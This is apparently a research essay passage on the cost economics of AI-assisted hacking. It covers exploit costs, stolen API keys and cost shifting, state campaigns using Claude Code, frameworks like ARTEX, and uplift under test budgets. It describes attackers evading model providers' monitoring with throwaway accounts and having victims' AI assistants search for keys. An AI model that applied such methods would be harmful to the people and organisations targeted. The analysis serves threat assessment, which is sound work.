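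In the formula, every attempt has the same chance of success, but further attempts on the same targets usually yield fewer new successes. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, tested a system that lets a model write an exploit, run it on a copy of the blockchain and revise it, with up to five tries per run. They tested it on 36 contracts that thieves had already robbed. Running the system once on each contract with OpenAI's o3-pro cost about $129 in total and exploited 18 contracts, or about $7 per exploited contract. A second round cost another $129 and exploited only five more, or about $26 each.

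### What published attempts cost

The table compares costs from 2025 and 2026. Where a source gives both a cost per attempt and a success rate, the last column shows the cost divided by the success rate.

| Source | What the money bought | Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou | Exploit for a contract known to be vulnerable | o3-pro | $3.59 | 54% | $6.62 |
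| Gervais and Zhou | The same | Qwen3 MoE | $0.03 | 18% | $0.17 |
| Xiao and colleagues | New flaw in a contract, with an exploit | GPT-5 | $1.22 | 0.07% | $1,738 |
| Kues | New flaws in WordPress, with an exploit | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | about $25 | one reported success | at least $25 |
| Pedhapati | Exploit for the browser engine in Discord | Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,283 for 22 sessions | one reported success | $2,283 |

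Most of the difference between $6.62 and $1,738 comes from the choice of targets. Gervais and Zhou tested only vulnerable contracts, while Xiao and colleagues paid for thousands of runs on contracts that may have had no flaw. If only one contract in a thousand were vulnerable, o3-pro's cost per success would rise from $6.62 to about $6,600.

The cheap model is also worse than it looks in the table. Qwen3 MoE, an open-weight model, cracked eight contracts in two rounds, and o3-pro cracked 23. Only OpenAI's two models cracked the most valuable contract, which accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million that all the exploits would have taken. Elsewhere in the paper, Gervais and Zhou allow $3 per contract for other computing costs. Adding that to each attempt raises the cost per success to about $12 for o3-pro and $17 for Qwen3 MoE, which makes Qwen3 MoE the more expensive of the two despite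 its cheaper tokens.

A better model may also steal more through the same flaw. On one contract in Xiao and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated funds and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus also attacked other pools of money with the same flaw.

However, paying more doesn't reliably buy a better result. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tested ten configurations of AI agents on smart-contract flaws. On exploits, DeepSeek V4 scored 37% at $0.37 per case, close to Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 42% at $4.45. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $14.92 per case and scored only 20%.

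*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) gave five agents up to six hours on each of 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit. The best agent had scored 61% on the original EVMBench tasks, whose flaws follow well-known patterns. The agents often failed to understand how a contract depended on others, or gave up after repeated errors. These results are hard to reconcile with the successes in the other studies. The tools, targets and definition of success differ between studies, so the cost per success in one is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay elsewhere.

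CyberInsider reports that Adam Kues, of the security company Searchlight Cyber, had a model spend a little over ten hours examining the code of WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The $25 figure is a share of his $200 subscription, so it doesn't show what the same tokens would have cost at list price. It also leaves out his time and any searches that found nothing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* says the same work would have taken a human researcher weeks or months.

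The Discord exploit took Mohan Pedhapati, of the security company Hacktron, a week and 2.3 billion tokens, according to the news site The Slop. The total of $2,283 works out to only about $1 per million tokens, probably because most of them were cached input. That total is very little to pay for an exploit that might work on millions of people's computers, but it is more than an attacker could take by emptying a single contract holding $1,000.

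These prices don't cover a full intrusion, in which the attacker also has to take over the rest of the network and find something worth stealing. That work is getting faster too. *The WordPress Chain Massacre* (Ryan A., 2026) describes how the security company Calif used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build the remaining steps from Kues's flaw to control of the whole server. This took under an hour instead of the usual few weeks.

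### Do attackers break even before defenders?

Gervais and Zhou argue that the economics favour attackers. They assume that one contract in a thousand has a flaw of the kind they tested, and calculate that an attacker makes a profit if an exploit is worth $6,000, while a defender needs $60,000. The attacker's figure is close to what a simple calculation gives:

break-even exploit value = cost per attempt ÷ (share of contracts with a flaw × success rate)

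If each attempt with o3-pro costs $3.59 and the system cracks 63% of contracts, as it did on a standard benchmark, this is $3.59 ÷ (0.001 × 0.63), or about $5,700. Including the extra $3 of computing per contract would raise it to about $10,500.

Gervais and Zhou's defender earns a reward, known as a bug bounty, for reporting flaws. The tenfold gap would be expected if the bounty is a tenth of what a thief could take. Cheaper inference doesn't change this ratio. If the cost per attempt fell tenfold, attackers would break even at $600 and bounty hunters at $6,000.

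A contract's owner is in a much better position than a bounty hunter. The owner stands to lose the full amount, so protecting it is worth as much to the owner as stealing it is to the thief. The owner also has to check only one contract, for a few dollars, while the thief has to search about a thousand to find a vulnerable one. A software company can also give the model source code and design notes that outsiders can't see, although this helps less with smart contracts, whose code is often public. It doesn't risk losing access to the model halfway through, as an attacker using a stolen key does. Each fix protects every customer who installs it, so the cost per customer can be tiny.

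These advantages help only if someone can fix the flaw. In *CyberChainBench*, the best model produced acceptable fixes in 21% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fixes blocked 99% of attacks, but only 1% were acceptable because the rest broke normal use of the contract. Xiao and colleagues' agent found flaws in two contracts. They got no reply from the developers of the first and couldn't find a way to contact the developers of the second. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money in the first contract, but a thief used the flaw in the second to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

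Defenders also have to act quickly. Gervais and Zhou report in their abstract that the chance of success is 86% to 89% if the analysis starts immediately and 6% to 21% after a week's delay. These ranges aren't comparable, because the first is the chance of finishing before the thief strikes, while the second also requires the model to find a working exploit. On the second measure, a week's delay cuts o3-pro's chance by more than half, from 46.5% to 21%.

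### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs on about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a server. Researchers had found several of the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). Calif then used AI to build working exploits. OpenAI said that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

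A criminal gang could probably have afforded the same work. It would have paid for the exploit only once and could have used it against many websites. If the exploit had cost as much as the Discord one, a gang that broke into 10,000 servers would have spent 23 cents on inference per server. Even a tenfold price rise would have made little difference.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws to October 17. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempts by the day after the fixes came out, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Yet SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation as of October 26. Unit 42 had just withdrawn its statement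 that an attack on a European government agency was related to the flaws.

The best evidence of success at that point came from decoy servers run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Attackers ran commands on them 35 times on October 24. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports Karimi's warning that his set-up favoured the attack, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on ordinary servers.

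Evidence of real break-ins soon followed. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a campaign that the Israeli security company Dream discovered. The attackers, whom Dream suspects of links to China, narrowed a list of about 19,000 exposed firewalls to 240 suitable targets. They then combined the PHP flaws with an older one to take over 25 servers, roughly one in ten of those targets, including three in a network affiliated with the U.S. government. Their scripts showed signs of AI assistance, and they had installed Anthropic's Claude Code and set up a hacking tool to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. The attackers chose their targets carefully, and if they were working for a state, the price of inference probably mattered little to them.

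The danger hasn't passed, since *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw on November 23. But on December 3, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. That question would make little sense if mass break-ins had followed, though some victims may not know about a break-in or may have kept it quiet.

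The main obstacle for attackers seems to have been building an exploit that works on many kinds of server. The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency said the flaws were harder to exploit than expected. The security startup Tolmo built an exploit in less than a day, but an exploit that works in a laboratory may fail on servers with other settings. The security writer Sanabria found that the public exploits didn't seem to work at all. Calif and another security company, Trail of Bits, had working exploits but didn't release them. The head of Trail of Bits said his company's exploit worked on several standard set-ups, so a skilled team could build a reliable attack.

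Whittaker also credits a months-long effort to secretly give fixes to the largest web hosts before announcing the flaws. By the time most attackers knew what to look for, many of the targets that were easiest to reach in bulk were already safe.

The PHP case is therefore weak evidence that high prices prevent hacking. An attacker with more money could have paid for more attempts, but the possible gains would have justified a large bill at any recent price. Most attackers seem to have lacked the skill to build a reliable exploit with a model's output before the fixes spread.

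### If cost per success fell tenfold

A lower price matters most when every target needs its own search. Xiao and colleagues excluded about 20,650 contracts that had public code but less than $1,000 available to trade. Scanning those at $1.22 each would cost about $25,000. If one in 1,425 were vulnerable, as in the main group, the scans would find 14 or 15 flaws at a cost of $1,738 each, which is more than any of the contracts was likely to yield. If the price of a scan fell tenfold, each flaw would cost $174 to find, and an attacker could profit from contracts that yield only a few hundred dollars.

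Discounted access has a similar but smaller effect. If a thief had bought GPT-5's tokens from a reseller at 60% off, the inference cost per vulnerable contract would have been $695, and the average profit per exploit would have risen from $109 to about $1,150.

Cheaper inference makes ordinary businesses more exposed if they use software few others use, as Carlini and colleagues predicted. Suppose breaking into a small firm's booking system takes $2,000 of inference, and finding something valuable and collecting the money adds $300 in other costs. The attack is profitable only if it brings in more than $2,300. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, that threshold falls to $500, less than a fivefold drop, because the other costs stay the same. Another tenfold drop in the price of inference would lower the threshold only to $320.

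If the price of a given ability keeps falling 5- to 10-fold each year, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, a tenfold fall would take 12 to 17 months. Agents are also becoming more efficient. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens Claude models needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations, in just under six months. If that pace continued and token prices stayed the same, the cost of a successful exploit would fall tenfold in about a year.

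Cheaper attempts also attract competitors, and money in a contract can be stolen only once. Soon after Xiao and colleagues' agent found two flaws, a thief reached one and a volunteer reached the other. If ten people run the same search, most will pay for it and find the money gone. Owners can also run the search and fix what it finds before releasing the contract, so that thieves pay to search and find nothing to steal. The targets most at risk are therefore those whose owners don't check them, which may be small businesses with old software that nobody maintains.

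### Expensive models for new flaws, cheap ones for old flaws

The cost of running the best model has been rising, while the price of any given level of ability has been falling. Finding a new flaw in well-tested software may take the best model and many attempts. Attacking a known flaw takes less ability, because the published fix shows where the problem is, and sometimes a working exploit is already public. In 2024, GPT-4 could exploit known flaws when given a description of them, and much cheaper models are now more capable.

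Raising the price of the leading models would therefore mainly affect attackers and defenders searching for new flaws. It wouldn't protect a server whose owner hasn't installed last year's updates. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and Whittaker expects patching to go on for some time. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, attackers may be able to run one on their own hardware and build a reliable PHP exploit in 2027, while some of those servers are still vulnerable.

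PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, argues that attackers who use local models to check large amounts of code are limited by how much time they will spend on a target, rather than how many tokens they can afford. In one test it covers, software running a local model found a previously unknown flaw in the program myVesta within eight hours. At that pace, one machine running nonstop could examine about 90 targets in a month. The machine is a fixed cost, so another failed attempt would take time but add almost no expense.

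## What reported cases show

Most of the cost figures for phishing and hacking come from experiments by people who weren't trying to make a living from crime. If the same economics hold for real attackers, reports of their attacks should show certain patterns:

- Attackers who want profit and pay for their own inference should choose cheap models, and many should find someone else to pay. Small-time criminals who routinely bought the leading models at list price would count against this.
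- Attackers with very valuable targets should use the best model they can get, because even a large bill is small compared with the gain.
- Attacks that earn little per target should become more common as prices fall, and the typical victim should become smaller or poorer.

### The rise since September

In the blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 24, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, describes a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that give a language model hacking tools and guide it through an attack. Developers originally wrote these programs for security teams that test an organisation's defences by attacking it.

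Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying these attacks are low-cost because attackers combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." These are the two savings we would expect from the break-even condition, a cheaper model or someone else's account. The quote mentions them together and doesn't show which matters more.

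The NCSC singles out ARTEX, a framework that is free to download. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), attackers were misusing it within weeks of its July release. The NCSC says that none of the exploited weaknesses are new, and that the frameworks give a typical attacker no ability they couldn't get elsewhere. Yet it also says the frameworks provide an "uplift in capability", because they work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run at scale. Both statements make sense if the frameworks mainly change what an attack costs, rather than what attackers can do.

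American agencies describe the same trend. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of December 5, reports campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide, including governments and police. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order requires agencies to use that term (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI does not name the victims or say how many attacks there were. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, says only that it has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

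The evidence had looked different three weeks before the NCSC's post. On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers were finding and fixing flaws in record numbers. In October, they fixed more than a thousand in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Martin (2026) had reported much the same in September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

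The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods and different kinds of weakness. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is a chapter of an annual review released on November 3, but the review covers the year to August 31, before the rise began. The surge is in discoveries of new flaws, while the attacks the chapter describes exploit old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and missing updates. Old weaknesses take less ability to exploit, so cheap models should increase attacks on them first.

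### Agents that hunt for model keys

In November 2026, Amazon reported that attackers were using ARTEX to look for AI companies' API keys. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* says that AI agents targeted applications that store the keys they use to connect to AI providers. Many of these applications are gateways, which pass a company's requests to several providers, so breaking into one may give an attacker several keys. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) says the agents were scanning for any exposed gateway that held keys.

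Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, reports that attempted attacks on AI systems in MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy servers, rose by about 800% in six months. In one, an agent attempted a break-in in under 13 minutes, almost without human help. The data cover attempts on decoys, not how many keys attackers stole from real companies. The number of attempts also depends partly on how many decoys imitate AI software, so the rise across the internet may have been smaller.

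A hunt like this is profitable only if the keys bring in more than the agents' tokens cost. Suppose each search takes an agent 1,000 steps, and one search in 200 finds a working key. With caching, finding a key costs $108 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and about $6,800 on Claude Fable 5.2. If the thief resells the tokens at half price, a key with a $250 spending cap brings in at most $125, which barely covers the cost of finding it on the cheaper model. A key that yields $20,000 worth of tokens brings in $10,000, which covers the cost on either model. Thieves who run the hunt on keys they have already stolen don't pay for the tokens.

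*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy logins for Amazon's cloud service. Over six days, someone stole 53 of them and tried to use each one on the cheapest model Amazon sells within ten seconds of stealing it. The thief was probably testing whether the logins worked, which doesn't require a good answer, rather than showing a preference for cheap models.

In October, an attacker added malicious code to LiteLLM, a popular gateway program. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads of the infected version. About four and a half hours after uploading it, the attacker was trying stolen cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach.

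These thieves clearly valued access to models, but we know less about what they wanted it for, since a reseller such as Jet Night needs keys as much as a hacker does. Some intruders also had other uses for the computers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, by Microsoft researchers Gund and Maniath (2026), describes attacks on AI gateways that involved both stealing logins and mining cryptocurrency.

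### Who paid for the model

AI companies sometimes publish enough about a case to show whose account the attacker used. The table covers five cases from 2025, and the last column is partly inference.

| Case | Attacker | Access to a model | Who probably paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations | A criminal | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | The attacker |
| Step-by-step improvements to malware | A Russian-speaking programmer | ChatGPT accounts opened with temporary email addresses | OpenAI |
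| Sexual images of celebrities | A group that also resold access | Stolen keys to Microsoft's Azure service | Microsoft's customers |
| LameHug | A group linked to Russian military intelligence | An open-weight model on a hosting service | The host, or people whose keys the group had stolen |
| Malicious versions of the programming tool Nx | Unknown thieves | AI assistants on the victims' computers | The victims |

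In the extortion case, Anthropic reported that some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Someone who made a hundred runs at $120 each against one victim would spend $12,000, or 2.4% of a $500,000 demand. The attacker wanted profit but had little reason to choose a cheap model. That choice depends on the value of each target, which can be as high for a profit-seeking criminal as for a spy.

The malware programmer used each ChatGPT account for one conversation and then abandoned it, according to OpenAI. Each conversation would cost very little even at list price, so the programmer was probably trying to stay hidden rather than save money. New accounts made it harder for OpenAI to connect the requests and see what the programmer was building.

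The thieves in the Nx case found a new way to shift the cost. Their code had the AI assistants on infected computers look for passwords and keys, so each victim paid for the search of their own machine. The thieves paid nothing for inference however many computers they reached, so they could scale a search tailored to each victim as easily as spam. In May of that year, Carlini and colleagues had predicted that models would soon read through infected computers, but they had assumed that the attacker would pay.

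A spending cap would hardly help against this kind of theft, because reading half a million tokens of someone's files costs $4 at Fable 5.2's input price, too little for most people to notice on their bill.

### Spies and their budgets

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers. The company estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. It said the hackers got into a small number of the targets.

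Cost was probably not an obstacle. If the agent had made a hundred runs of 1,000 steps against each of the thirty targets, the campaign would cost $360,000 at Fable 5.2's current prices without caching, or about $102,000 with it. A small gang would need to be confident of a large return before spending that much, but a government that wants secrets from a ministry or a chip maker could easily afford it.

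The risk of detection was a bigger drawback of using Claude for the hackers than the price. Anthropic, an American company, could read their requests, and it eventually noticed the operation and closed their accounts. The hackers may have thought Claude's ability was worth the risk. Claude still made mistakes that slowed them down, such as reporting logins that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

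Other hackers with suspected state backing have used less capable AI. LameHug, which Ukrainian officials linked with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28, needed only simple commands, so it used a mid-sized open-weight model. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that Storm-0940, a hacking group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX to try to break into software suppliers. The attackers in the PHP case had set up both Claude Code and Chinese open-weight models.

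Being able to afford the best model doesn't give spies a reason to use it for easy work. The NCSC's annual review says that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have a fix.

### What the reports leave out

Anthropic can report only on people who use Claude, and OpenAI only on people who use its own models, so neither sees an attacker who runs DeepSeek's model on a rented server. If every spy used open-weight models for nine jobs out of ten and Claude for the tenth, Anthropic's reports would include only the tenth and make it look as if spies relied on Claude. Google's reports are somewhat broader. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers misuse of other companies' tools, and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) says the tracker found both state groups and criminals adopting frameworks with several agents.

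The attackers that investigators catch may also be the careless ones. ARTEX's control page was open to the internet by default, and many users never locked it. McCarthy and Ramati could follow both sides of one attack because the attacker had exposed the logs. ARTEX users also often leave words like "pentest" in the names of the accounts they create. An attacker who changes these settings and names is much harder to recognise as an ARTEX user and may not be counted.

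Noisy tools can make attacks appear to increase when they haven't. In a hypothetical example, defenders detect 20% of 1,000 attacks a month, or 200. If attackers then use noisy agents for 300 of the 1,000, and defenders detect 60% of those and still 20% of the rest, detections rise by 60%, to 320. The NCSC does say that the frameworks are easy to detect, though this may change if developers start to design them for stealth.

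Security companies have an interest in alarming figures because they sell protection. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 such companies, which reported that breaches had risen by 30% to 100%. McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, and their article, which reports that requests for Wiz's help with break-ins tripled, also advertises its detection products. Requests for help also rise when frightening news makes people look more closely at their systems. Still, some companies were turning customers away, which would be odd if the rise were only marketing.

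The reports come from fewer independent sources than their number suggests. Google owns both Wiz and Mandiant, so their findings and those of Google's threat intelligence group all come from one company. Several news stories about key-hunting agents rely only on evidence from Amazon's decoys.

The NCSC's evidence is better in this respect. According to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, NCSC assessments combine classified intelligence with material from industry, academics and public sources. The NCSC doesn't sell security products, but it also has an interest in the subject because it is involved in two AI defence projects with £130 million of government funding.

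### Cheaper, better or easier?

Even if attacks have risen as much as the NCSC and the security companies believe, falling prices may not be the reason. Models became more capable over the same months, and ARTEX gave attackers a ready-made tool.

The attacks rose suddenly soon after ARTEX's release, which suggests that the tool drove the increase. If the price of a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it falls by only 33% to 44% in three months. That gradual decline could make some attacks profitable, but it doesn't easily explain a sudden rise. However, DeepSeek's current prices also date from September, so a cheap and capable open-weight model may have become available just as the attacks increased.

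A free tool removes part of the fixed cost, F, while a cheaper model lowers the cost per target, so which one saves an attacker more depends on the number of targets. Suppose a tool like ARTEX would cost $16,120 to build, the value Heiding and colleagues put on developing their phishing tool. Getting it free would save an attacker with 100 targets $161 per target. Switching from Fable 5.2 to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saves about $33 per run, if the cheaper model can do the job. With one run per target, the free tool saves more up to about 480 targets, after which the cheaper model does.

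McCarthy and Ramati tied one ARTEX campaign to more than a dozen organisations over about three weeks. On these figures, an attacker of that size gains far more from the free tool than from cheap tokens. The real number of targets may be much higher, because the count excludes victims who never noticed the attempts.

Removing ARTEX from GitHub did not stop it from spreading. ThreatRoundup says the tool disappeared from the site on October 8. A count up to November 24 found 8,427 of its control pages on the open internet, and 90% of them first appeared after October 8. Some of the 8,427 pages belong to researchers and security teams.

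AI models were also becoming more capable. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models have solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no planted flaw to find. Their success can't explain attacks in September if those models weren't available then, and the attackers the NCSC describes exploited old weaknesses, which doesn't require the best model. But general improvements in models could have made those attacks more reliable.

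### Which predictions hold up

The reported cases most strongly support cost shifting, where criminals run models at someone else's expense. The NCSC names illegal resellers, thieves test stolen logins for model access within seconds or hours, and agents now search for keys automatically. Many criminals work hard to avoid paying for inference, which suggests that they don't usually pay for it themselves.

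The evidence that profit-seeking attackers choose cheap models because of the price is weaker. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Eric Loui of CrowdStrike says that attackers get by with older models whose safeguards "are easy to overcome". Bitsight's forum study also found that members choose open-weight models mainly to avoid refusals and bans. Such models would be attractive even if they cost as much as Claude. Thieves who don't pay have no reason to economise, and in the case that Wiz followed, they asked for the best model first.

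Attackers with valuable targets sometimes use a leading model, as in the extortion and espionage cases. But LameHug and Storm-0940 show that the difficulty of the work matters as well as the value of the target. A better prediction is that an attacker will use an expensive model when the gain is large and a cheaper one would probably fail.

The prediction about low-value attacks remains untested. Johnson writes that attackers no longer face any meaningful financial constraint when they choose targets. If so, attacks on small firms and obscure software should be increasing, but the victims in the news are mostly governments, hospitals and technology companies. That may be because attacks on small victims often don't make the news. People also still choose the targets, so their time limits how many small victims are worth attacking. A useful test would compare the size of victims and the money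 lost per attack before and after a fall in prices, using insurance claims or police reports instead of news stories.

### Separating price from ability

Prices usually change when a new model is released. Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models now cost a fifth less than the versions before them, but they are also better, so a rise in misuse after their release could come from the lower price or the improvement. The clearest evidence of the effect of price would come from a price change on the same model.

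Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027, and can compare how much abuse it detects before and after. Some abusers pay for their accounts, and others use stolen keys. If price matters, abuse from paid accounts should fall more than abuse through stolen keys, because the thieves don't pay. A similar fall in both would suggest another cause, such as better detection. Google would also need to know where the paying abusers went, because if they moved to DeepSeek's model, abuse would fall at Google without anyone being safer.

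DeepSeek's prices double at busy hours, which allows a similar test every day. Attackers who care about the price would probably move their large jobs to cheaper hours. But they might also run jobs at those hours because that is when they work, so DeepSeek would have to compare them with attackers on a hosting service that charges the same price all day.

Investigators could also study how misuse changes when models become more capable at the same price. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, has the same list prices as GPT-4o-mini but is far more capable. If investigators recorded which model the attacker used in each break-in, how many tokens it took and who paid, they could see which attacks became common only after the better model was available at that price. CrowdStrike and Wiz already recover some of this information from attackers' logs, but a useful comparison would need the same details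 from failed attacks, which companies have much less reason to investigate.

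## Estimating uplift when someone else pays

Investigators can rarely separate the effect of a model's price from the effect of its ability in real attacks, so most estimates of uplift come from tests. Testers have to decide how many tokens the model may use and how many times it may retry. An agent that nearly always fails on a $500 budget may nearly always succeed on a $50,000 one, so an uplift estimate means little unless the reader knows the test's budget.

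### Uplift as a function of budget

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability q and costs c, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. A budget of B pays for B ÷ c attempts, which gives

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^(B ÷ c)

The table applies this to an invented hacking task with q = 0.5% and c = $50.

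| Budget | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10 | 5% |
| $5,000 | 100 | 39% |
| $10,000 | 200 | 63% |
| $50,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

The average cost per success is $10,000 ($50 ÷ 0.5%), but an attacker who spends that much has more than one chance in three of having no successes.

Someone with a stolen key is limited by how many attempts they can run per day and how many days the key lasts, not by money. At 20 attempts a day for 21 days, a thief makes 420 attempts and has an 88% chance of at least one success, while the key's owner gets a bill for $21,000. If the owner notices after three days, the thief has made only 60 attempts and the chance is 26%.

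If keys instead last 420 attempts on average, but have the same chance of being cut off after each attempt, the chance of success falls from 88% to about 68%. This is because many keys stop working early, and the extra attempts on long-lived keys add little.

### Why extra attempts add less than the formula predicts

Some targets have no weakness that the model can find. Suppose half the targets give the model a 1% chance per attempt and the other half give it none. The average is still 0.5%. With ten attempts per target, the attacker breaks into about 5% of the targets, just as before. With a thousand attempts, the attacker breaks into 50% of them instead of 99%. Evaluators with a $500 test budget could not tell these two situations apart.

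Similarly, the second round of Gervais and Zhou's smart-contract test cost as much as the first but exploited far fewer contracts. Longer attempts also bring diminishing returns. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests by AISI and the testing company Irregular. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the tokens allowed per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI says a model's success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens.

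The same 50 million tokens would cover 25 separate attempts of 2 million each. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, which would be much better than one long attempt. But a 5% average can come from a model that always solves five tasks in a hundred and never solves the rest. Repeating short attempts at the same task would then gain nothing, and only a longer attempt could help.

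Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts if they learn from failed attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) looked at how an attacker with a fixed computing budget could best improve an agent's score on a set of hacking puzzles. Spending less than $36 on computing improved performance by more than 40%. Even simple refinement of the agent's instructions worked better than running the same agent repeatedly, so tests that only repeat attempts can understate the threat.

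This works best where the attacker can start over after each failure. On a real network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm, and the defender may then fix the flaw, which makes q zero for everyone.

### How testers set budgets

Testers limit tokens, steps or time to keep tests affordable. Until late 2025 the limits made little difference, because most agents got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. AISI found that newer models can make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers usually allow. About 8% of its tasks were solvable only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

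A single attempt is still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

Irregular suggests looking for the budget per attempt that gives the lowest cost per success. If the budget is too low, hardly any attempts succeed, and if it is too high, the tester pays for long runs that went wrong hours earlier. A paying attacker should choose the same budget. A thief loses no money by letting a doubtful run continue, but may still stop it if a new attempt would be a better use of the time left before the stolen key stops working.

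Larger budgets may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents on hacking puzzles and on investigations of security records at different spending levels. Success at hacking rose steadily with the money spent per attempt, while the strongest models came close to their best results on the investigations within about 20 tool calls. The two tasks are very different, however, so the comparison is weak evidence about other defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws.

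### AISI's simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into and take over. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress at that limit.

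AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. At a true success rate of 30%, an attacker who could make five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a route in. The table combines figures from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, with the count of 12 runs from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in that headline are well below the median.

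| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | all | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but it may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in 20. Even so, it is reliable enough that extra attempts would add little, and stealing the tokens would save an attacker only $168 per run.

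The cost of the same feat fell by about 60% between the two versions of Astra. OpenAI's list price fell by only a fifth, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens or caching more of them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar change one generation earlier. Successful runs cost substantially less with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, even at identical token prices.

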